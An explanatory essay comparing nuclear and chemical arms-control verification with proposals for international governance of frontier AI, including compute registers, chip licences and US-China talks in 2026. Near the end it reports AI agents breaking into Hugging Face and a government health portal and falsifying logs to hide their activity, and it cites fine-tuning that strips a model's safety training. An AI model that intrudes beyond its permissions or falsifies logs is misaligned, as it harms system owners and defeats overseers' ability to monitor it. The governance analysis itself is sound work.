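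It is hard to tell whether a nuclear plant is civilian or military, but nuclear plants have few uses beyond energy and weapons, so governments could tolerate close inspection. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They did not mention any wider military danger, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

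The cases fit the theory fairly well, though one of the four categories contains only two cases and another only five. Rating each technology as either high or low also takes judgement, and the raters knew which negotiations had failed. In several cases governments had little interest in an agreement, so the technology may have made no difference.

### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors start with bookkeeping. They take the amount of plutonium a plant had at the beginning of a period, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains. The result is called "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900, it should have 200 left. If measurements show only 190, then 10 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes or lost in the waste, or the measurements may be wrong.

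Measurement is particularly difficult in a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used fuel in acid and the plutonium flows through as a liquid. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the operator can measure it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms are in doubt, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

If the 80 kilograms is treated as one standard deviation, about 260 kilograms (3.3 standard deviations) would have to be missing for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. That is enough for more than thirty bombs by the IAEA's count.

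Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) used a figure of 8,000 kilograms for the plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan and warned that diversion of tens of kilograms a year could go undetected. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but the arithmetic supports its warning if bookkeeping is the only safeguard. SRS Watch (2023), another campaign group, cites the Japanese power companies' lower estimate of 6.6 tonnes, which would still leave 66 kilograms in doubt.

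The problem is mostly scale. Japan's older plant at Tokai separated only 259 kilograms in 2004, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Data*, and 1 per cent of that is well under a significant quantity. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports that the throughput of Barnwell, a large American plant of the late 1970s, made the IAEA's detection goals hard to meet. The IAEA still aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity, though the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* notes that the agency no longer applies its goals everywhere.

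One remedy is to balance the accounts more often. The plant in the example handles about 667 kilograms a month, so a monthly balance leaves only 6.7 kilograms in doubt. But a thief could take 5 kilograms every month and have 60 by the end of the year. Adding the months together helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel and leave about 23 kilograms in doubt for the year (6.7 × √12). If one instrument always reads slightly high, the errors do not cancel, and 80 kilograms are again in doubt.

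### What seals, cameras and inspectors add

A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since an inspector measured the contents. A camera shows whether anyone moved a container when the operator reported no movement. Both work well for fuel rods and sealed cans, which inspectors can count, but less well for liquid in a pipe. Large reprocessing plants therefore also need instruments that monitor the tanks, samples that inspectors can test themselves, and checks that the pipes match the declared design.

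Suppose bookkeeping would miss a particular theft 90 per cent of the time and surveillance would miss it 20 per cent of the time. If the two fail independently, both will miss it 18 per cent of the time. A government that owns the plant and knows where the cameras are can evade both more often, so it helps to plan the monitoring before construction begins. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* dates the first discussions with the IAEA to 1988, when no model for such a large plant existed. By January 2023 the plant was 25 years behind schedule and had not begun commercial operation.

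None of this helps with a plant that inspectors don't know about. Before 1991, inspectors checked the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, under which a country provides more information and opens more places to inspectors, but countries can decline to join it. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, in one year early in the 2020s the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries. In another 60, it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. In 45 countries that had not brought the Protocol into force, it could draw conclusions only about the material the government had declared. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for the five nuclear-weapon states cover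 only selected facilities.

An international body can ease the dilemma because its inspectors could report only whether a country is complying. Coe and Vaynman suggest this but warn that both sides must trust the body to report cheating and to keep out spies. Keeping spies out is harder to promise after they infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Argentina and Brazil also inspect each other through a joint agency (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 2024), so neither has to rely on the IAEA alone.

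### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but provided for no inspectors, no compulsory declarations and no organisation to run it. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty allows members to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal depends largely on its owner's intentions.

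The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in a network called Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to violations in 1992.

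Western governments had accepted a treaty they could not verify because the loss from being cheated (C in the notation used for the Baruch Plan) looked small to them. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Their judgement about American security was reasonable, but it gave the Soviet Union very little reason to comply.

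The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stricter. Members must declare their weapons, the plants that made them and many civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague inspects these sites and watches the weapons being destroyed. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspected government may cover sensitive equipment or limit access to certain rooms, provided it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way. The chemical industry pressed for such protections because it feared for its trade secrets.

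By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspection helped, because each government could see that the others were destroying theirs. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than biological ones, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, along with shells and storage sites. A biological programme can grow a new stock from a small sample, in the same kind of fermenter that makes vaccines, and quickly destroy the evidence.

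Inspectors were only part of the reason for the difference. By 1993 the Cold War was over, Russia had agreed to on-site inspections of a kind the Soviet Union had refused in 1972, and both large owners wanted to get rid of their ageing stockpiles. The Soviet government of the 1970s might well have cheated on a treaty with inspections too, but probably on a smaller scale.

The chemical inspectors also failed in important cases. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Its declaration was incomplete, and investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. In September 2017 the organisation confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. Less than six months later, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent to poison a former spy, Sergei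 Skripal, in Salisbury. Inspectors who watch a declared stockpile being destroyed learn very little about whether the country has an undeclared one. Challenge inspections were meant to let them look for undeclared weapons, but no member asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years.

Governments tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put secrets about biological defence and commercial research at risk. If both claims were right, this was the most severe form of the dilemma between detecting violations and protecting secrets. Governments have done better at banning behaviour that others can see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Their use is far easier to observe than laboratory work, although a victim learns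 of the violation only after the attack.

### Helping a rival to lock up its weapons

Secrecy can also make it harder for one country to help make another's weapons safer. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began to fit these locks in the early 1960s. It had an interest in Soviet weapons having them too, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted.

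*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. The basic idea of a coded lock is simple enough to explain in a speech, and American officials described it publicly in 1962. A rival can use the idea to design its own lock without showing anyone its bombs.

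More advanced locks sit deep inside the weapon, so that trying to bypass them disables it. Explaining how to build one may reveal how the American bomb works, and checking that it suits a Russian or Chinese bomb may require knowing about that bomb. Written instructions are rarely enough, because engineers learn much of this work by doing it together. Ding therefore concludes that sharing the more complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust. American and Russian laboratories developed such a relationship after the Cold War. Similar contacts with Chinese laboratories began in the mid-1990s but collapsed by the end of the decade amid American accusations of espionage.

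A country that shares only simple ideas takes less risk, but it cannot tell whether its rival has used them well. Better locks might also make a rival confident enough to spread its weapons among more units. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues from the example of the coded locks that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but that help with safety must not also improve a competitor's capabilities.

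Trust of this kind takes years to build and can outlast official relations only if someone maintains it. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), strategic competition has since disrupted official contact on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, as part of a dialogue that has continued since 2018.

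## Proposals for similar arrangements for advanced AI

Most proposals that apply the nuclear record to artificial intelligence give computer chips the role that uranium played in nuclear control. The consultants of 1946 built their plan around uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it. Similarly, nobody can at present train a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, without many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. People in the field call these chips and data centres "compute". During training, the chips carry out an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves.

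AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The comparison no longer holds once a model is trained, because the model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original.

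The proposals are based on four designs from nuclear history: an inspection agency like the IAEA, a conditional bargain like the NPT, a single international developer like the authority proposed in 1946, and a treaty that caps or halts development. In the table, the agency and the bargain come from Belfield, and the single developer comes from Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects AI much smarter than people to be lethal if anyone builds it with current methods.

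| | Inspection agency | Secure Chips Agreement | Joint laboratory | Treaty to halt development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Probably the United States and its allies | Chip-producing allies, then any state that follows the agency's rules | International, otherwise undecided | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China |
| Shared | Research, skills, access to compute | Advanced chips | Research in one secure facility | Existing AI, and compute for permitted uses |
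| Restricted | Frontier training without agreed safety checks | Chip exports to states that break the rules | The same research anywhere else | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
| Checks | Remote monitoring, later audits of data centres | Chip registry, random audits | A separate verification system | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence, interviews |
| Violators | Lose chips, if the agreement in the next column exists | Cannot buy more advanced chips in quantity | Left open | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

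### An inspection agency

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" became common in mid-2023. Supporters of the idea, or something close to it, included the United Nations Secretary-General, the Pope and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Few of them specified what inspectors would check, and critics soon attacked the analogy.

One objection was that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that government institutes can test models and produce the missing evidence. The nuclear record also suggests that governments need less agreement than this to cooperate, since Molotov and Dulles saw the danger of power reactors very differently and their governments still joined the International Atomic Energy Agency.

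Inspectors could check the data centres that train AI models, although critics who said that software is too intangible to inspect are right about finished models. The largest training runs would also be hard to hide. Belfield cites an estimate that by 2030 the largest could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much power as a city of a million people uses.

The last objection was that the IAEA had failed. Belfield thinks most assessors disagree, but Wasil is more guarded. The IAEA can investigate and report a country, but other governments have to act on the report. After it reported Iran, sanctions led to a deal that took effect in 2016, and the United States left two years later. When the chemical weapons organisation suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, Russia blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. An AI agency that referred violators to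 the Council would face a similar problem, since the United States and China can both veto action there.

Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would both promote the technology and set and check safety standards. It would start by comparing what companies had published with what they had promised to publish, then add remote monitoring, and finally send inspectors. He notes that the IAEA took about thirteen years to agree its model for inspections under the NPT. He estimates that a new generation of frontier models appears every one to two years, so if an AI agency took as long, six to thirteen generations would appear in the meantime.

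He expects the agency to exclude China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at American chip controls and Western fear of espionage. Eisenhower's agency could have started without the Soviet Union because it mostly served countries that wanted reactors. An AI agency without China would inspect American and allied companies while their main foreign competitors trained models without its oversight. It might still improve safety at those companies, but it could not assure the American government about China's AI development.

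In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive version, modeled on the international bodies for aviation and shipping, that would certify governments instead of inspecting companies. This would expose fewer commercial secrets, but it would require trusting each national regulator to report honestly on firms that its government may want to see succeed.

### Access in return for following rules

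Cullen O'Keefe's Chips for Peace (2024) borrows its name and approach from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. According to Wasil's summary, the United States and its allies would agree to regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI, and set and enforce export controls. Benefit sharing means giving other states access to a technology or its gains, often in return for accepting rules.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement makes the exchange more explicit. Like the NPT's rule for exporters of nuclear material, it would let members export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states the new agency had found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could start buying again. Very few governments would have to set this up, since the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

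The threat of cutting off chip supply would work mainly because chips go out of date. A country can stockpile uranium for decades, but a company with three-year-old chips soon falls behind competitors that have new ones. Cutting off supply would keep a violator from the frontier, but its old chips would still work, so it would keep the capabilities it already had.

Belfield accepts that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the agreement as others resented the NPT. He also accepts that it would encourage smuggling and independent chip production. He judged in 2024 that an independent Chinese supply was years if not decades away. If he was wrong, the agreement would lose most of its power to constrain China, the country it matters most for.

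A deeper difficulty with copying the NPT is that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, as Hatz and a co-author point out. Enrichment is a physical property, so an inspector can measure whether uranium is at 4 per cent or 90 per cent. But a model that designs vaccines may also help to design a pathogen, and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. A state could therefore follow every rule about compute and still build a dangerous model.

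An alternative to limiting compute is "if-then commitments", in which developers would agree in advance which capabilities are dangerous and could continue unless tests showed that a model had one of them. This targets the danger more directly than counting chips does. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) objects that tests cannot find dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and prefers a limit on compute because it applies before the model exists. The two approaches seem to complement each other, since a compute limit can be used to identify which models deserve attention, and tests can then show some of what those models can do.

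### One international laboratory

Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI safety institute, proposed an "island" where a joint international laboratory would study superintelligent AI in a highly secure facility. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported a similar project, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for the last years before human-level AI. Hogarth's proposal is the closest of the AI proposals to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, because governments would ban the dangerous work everywhere else.

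Even with the laboratory, governments would have to detect and stop unauthorised projects, as Wasil says, so they would need most of the monitoring that an inspection agency needs. But the rule would be clearer, because any other large project of the same kind would be a violation, whatever its purpose, just as a uranium mine outside the control of the 1946 authority would have been.

The island is riskier than the 1946 plan in one respect, because it puts a single laboratory in one country, whereas that plan spread the authority's plants among many. If the host country seized the laboratory, it would have both the best model and the data centre to run it. Keeping copies of the model in several countries would remove that advantage, but each extra copy could be stolen.

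Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that CERN could include rivals because particle physics has little military use, while frontier AI has a great deal. He proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading Western companies, and compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies joined that programme in tiers, according to how much they paid. The programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

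He ranks this allied project against private and national ones on seven properties. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and those for peacefulness and avoiding rivalry are the most doubtful, because he also counts a clear lead over China as an advantage. Chinese officials might see little difference between an American project with allies and one without, much as Stalin was little reassured by an international authority in which Washington had most of the votes.

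### A cap or a halt

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop anyone from training a model above an agreed limit. They adapt most of the mechanisms from earlier work by MIRI researchers and compare the system to taxation. Governments first write the rules, as in a tax code. They then prevent most violations in advance through chip licences, export controls, production quotas and checks on customers, much as employers withhold tax from wages. Audits catch some of the rest. The analogy is helpful, but nobody can recall a model once it has spread, whereas a government can collect lost tax revenue the following year.

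The MIRI draft goes further. Governments would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. They would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit would prevent anyone from training an equivalent model in the same way.

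People could keep using existing AI, and the coalition would protect specialised work such as self-driving cars. It would lift the limits only once it judged that certain conditions had been met, such as a long record of success in making AI safe. This might take decades. An Executive Council, starting with the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The two would offer other countries security and access to compute if they joined, and put pressure on those that refused. This resembles what Coe and Vaynman call collusion, in which the superpowers jointly restrain everyone else.

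Scher and colleagues argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and many experts put the chance near that level. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that safety research needs more capable models to study, will find the drawbacks too great. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the political will does not yet exist. They propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency.

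Ordering the steps should be easier than in 1946, because the United States and China both have chips and can put them under monitoring in matching batches. The harder problem is that the chips would still exist if one country left. A set of 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a unit) could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days if each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The 1946 plan counted on two or three years' warning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips would give much more warning, perhaps a decade, but they chose to keep them so that people could keep using AI.

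### How compute monitoring would work

Monitoring would start with a register that gives each advanced chip a unique identity. Manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer of a chip until it was destroyed. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. The last registered holder would be responsible for a missing chip, which would give every seller a reason to check its customers.

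The owners of large data centres would then declare their chips and report large jobs they run for customers. Inspectors could compare the declarations with the register and check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company had 100,000 chips on the register and had secretly sold 2,000, an inspector who checked 150 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the company had sold only 230, the chance would fall to about 29 per cent, and the inspector would have to check about 1,300 chips to get back to 95 per cent.

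By 2024, several governments had adopted or discussed 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for extra scrutiny. At the speed assumed above, a training run of that size takes about 23,000 H100s working for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 230 H100s over the same period, and those chips would have cost roughly $7 million in 2025. Belfield's argument that training is too big to hide is convincing for the larger run but much weaker for the smaller one, so inspections have to be more intrusive if governments set a lower cap.

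The MIRI draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule follows the 1946 plan in making possession itself a violation, so inspectors who found 50 chips in an unmonitored warehouse would not have to prove what the owner meant to do with them. Enforcing it would require finding chips that owners bought before any register existed. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They expect some owners to refuse to declare their chips, and they doubt that the United States and China would believe each other's declarations.

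Within a declared data centre, someone has to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Several technical methods might help:

- **Challenges.** An auditor sends random chips a coded problem. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared job.
- **Location checks.** Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the computer that asked. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone has extracted the chip's secret key.
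- **Limits on connections.** Slow links between chips make it hard to join them into a cluster large enough for frontier training.
- **Licences.** A chip slows down or stops unless it receives a fresh electronic permit. Several governments could each hold part of the key, so that no one of them could switch it off or on alone.

Most of these methods need new chips, which would take years to replace the old ones. Until then, Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuous physical access to data centres. Some of those data centres may also serve a country's armed forces and intelligence agencies, so letting foreign inspectors verify compliance could expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same dilemma behind many failed arms control talks.

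### What compute monitoring would miss

The simplest gap is that once somebody has published or stolen a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and no register of training runs will show that. Altering the model is also cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this both to a model with published weights and to a commercial model, through its maker's service. A copied model can therefore become more dangerous without a training run anywhere near a threshold.

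More efficient training gradually weakens any fixed limit. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, or to one eighty-first after four years. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take about 1.2 × 10²², and the 16 chips that anyone may keep at home could train it in about 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same source, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven by itself.

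Proposals deal with this in opposite ways, depending on what the threshold is for. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time, so that regulators examine only the few largest models. Anyone who wants to keep a particular ability out of reach has to lower it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold, using broad tests to see how much ability a given amount of compute now produces. But each reduction brings more computers under inspection, eventually including ordinary ones.

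The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They call this regrettable but necessary. This part of the proposal has the weakest nuclear precedent. American law kept nuclear data secret, but governments never verified that foreign physicists had stopped thinking about bombs. An algorithm fits on a few pages and leaves no physical traces for inspectors to sample.

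Finally, running a model in certain ways can make it more capable than it was when training ended. Since late 2024, developers have improved results by letting models work on a problem for longer before answering. A threshold on training does not account for this. Inspectors could see that a data centre was busy, but the proposals allow existing models to be run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could already cause a catastrophe when run, governments would have to control its use too, which would be much more invasive. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop early.

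### What members could share, and take back

Many governments have a reason to want a bargain. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) reports a United Nations finding that the G7 countries belong to all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred states belong to none. Many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on it. But their governments have little to bargain with, because few have anything that the leading countries need as badly as they needed uranium when Portugal and South Africa, both uranium producers, helped to draft the IAEA's Statute.

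A benefit is useful for enforcement only if a supplier can stop providing it.

| Benefit | Could a supplier take it back? |
|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, immediately |
| Time on chips in a foreign data centre | Yes, immediately |
| Chips in the recipient's own country | It can stop new deliveries, but can disable installed chips only if they need a licence |
| Model weights | No |
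| Safety methods and staff training | No |
| Revenue | It can stop future payments |

A supplier can take back rented compute, like leased reactor fuel, but not model weights it has shared, which resemble the reprocessing chemistry that France published in 1955. Nobody should want to take back safety methods, because a government that breaks the rules is more dangerous if it also runs its models carelessly. Suppliers could give these methods away, as the United States did with the basic idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons, provided the methods did not also make a rival's models more capable.

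Nobody has yet offered governments much revenue. Belfield mentions two French ideas from 2024, a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. Such payments would be easy to suspend, but a government that thought AI vital to its security would be unlikely to give it up for a small share of another party's income.

The benefits that are easiest to withdraw also make the recipient most dependent on the supplier. Suppose access to foreign compute is worth 10 to a government, and breaking the rules is worth 8 but ends the access. The government will keep the rules if it trusts the supplier, but if it sees a 30 per cent chance that the supplier will cut it off anyway, over a trade dispute or after an election, the access is worth only 7 and the government does better by breaking the rules.

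Recent American policy gives governments grounds for such doubts. In January 2025 the United States announced a licensing system that would limit how much computing power companies could send to each country, then withdrew it in May. That August it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, a condition unrelated to safety. Gomes describes these changes and cites a warning that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off switch. Sharing control of the switch among several governments would reassure buyers, but any government with a veto could then protect a violator.

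### Whether restriction drives AI out of sight

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, raises a more basic problem for conditional access. Many developers publish the weights of their models, and these "open-weight" models are often the only advanced AI that poorer countries can run for themselves. Just 30 countries host public cloud centres with the necessary chips, and the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing performance. If governments restrict open models and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects users to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western rules, where fewer people could check their activity.

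His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the restrictions' benefits. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, that sum would buy about 5,000 H100s, more than twenty times the number needed to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 100 days. Smuggling on that scale is a serious problem for a low cap but a much smaller one for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. He also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity managers knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, which is weak evidence of how governments would behave. Neither example involves a restriction on open models, and he accepts that limits on access can reduce risk, especially for extreme capabilities.

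Gomes proposes leaving model weights open and putting the controls in the chips. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and send regular reports confirming compliance with the rules. Violators would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring, then lose their certification, and finally face export controls and lose access to shared compute. Regional bodies such as the African Union would do some of the checking, so that the rules did not come only from rich countries. The weakness of this plan is that the small open models he describes run on ordinary computers, which would not have these chips.

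His argument counts against denying chips or models to a country without offering it supervised access to them. The American refusal to share reactors before 1954 had a similar drawback. But open models also make conditional access harder to enforce, as competing reactor suppliers did, because a recipient with another source has less reason to accept conditions. A government that can download a fairly good model will not accept inspectors in exchange for a slightly better one. Suppliers would have to offer something that a download cannot replace, such as large amounts of compute or early use of the best models.

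### A smaller proposal from American and Chinese experts

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, published recommendations in September 2026 that do not require compute monitoring. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* sets out an American and a Chinese view of how armed forces use AI. Its proposals resemble the 1963 hotline more than the IAEA or the NPT.

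According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since the two governments could otherwise use the same words for very different practices. He further proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. If an automated defence struck back at what it took for an attack, one government could use the hotline to tell the other that nobody had ordered the strike.

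Each side could accept a hotline without trusting the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963. The ban on autonomous attacks is harder to check, because an intrusion looks much the same whether a person or a program started it. Neither government has endorsed the proposals. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the official dialogue and incident channel the two governments agreed to set up later that month also have no means of verification or enforcement.

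A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused American calls on the existing military line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officers will not speak to the United States until their leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days. The incidents Sisson and Jiang consider could leave a government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

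## Which of the conditions hold for AI in 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out computer tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were part of a safety exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account relayed by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Neither incident was military, but a government could easily mistake a similar one for a rival's attack.

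### What governments did between September and December

The broadest response, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is dated 21 September and places no obligations on its signatories. They want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model. They ask governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

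The list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Russia, India and Japan are missing. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons signed. Of the five places that dominate the supply of advanced chips, only the Netherlands signed. Other leaders can still add their names.

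The United States and China discussed AI bilaterally during trade talks in September, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. A few days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House used "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government used "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November".

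Neither announcement described how the channel would work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

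In a speech in New York on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted from its AI dialogue with China. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. He also said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

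Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the evidence for it is one American official's account.

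It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Three days before then, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned and suggested that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. A short delay would not mean much, since UDN describes the original commitment as a meeting in the last quarter of the year.

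### Fear of accidents and fear of each other

Some of the people who build the most capable AI say openly that it frightens them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays on 30 November urging more caution. In 1946, by contrast, General Groves, who had run the bomb project, told Congress that the United States needed the biggest arsenal. The warnings then came mostly from scientists with much less power.

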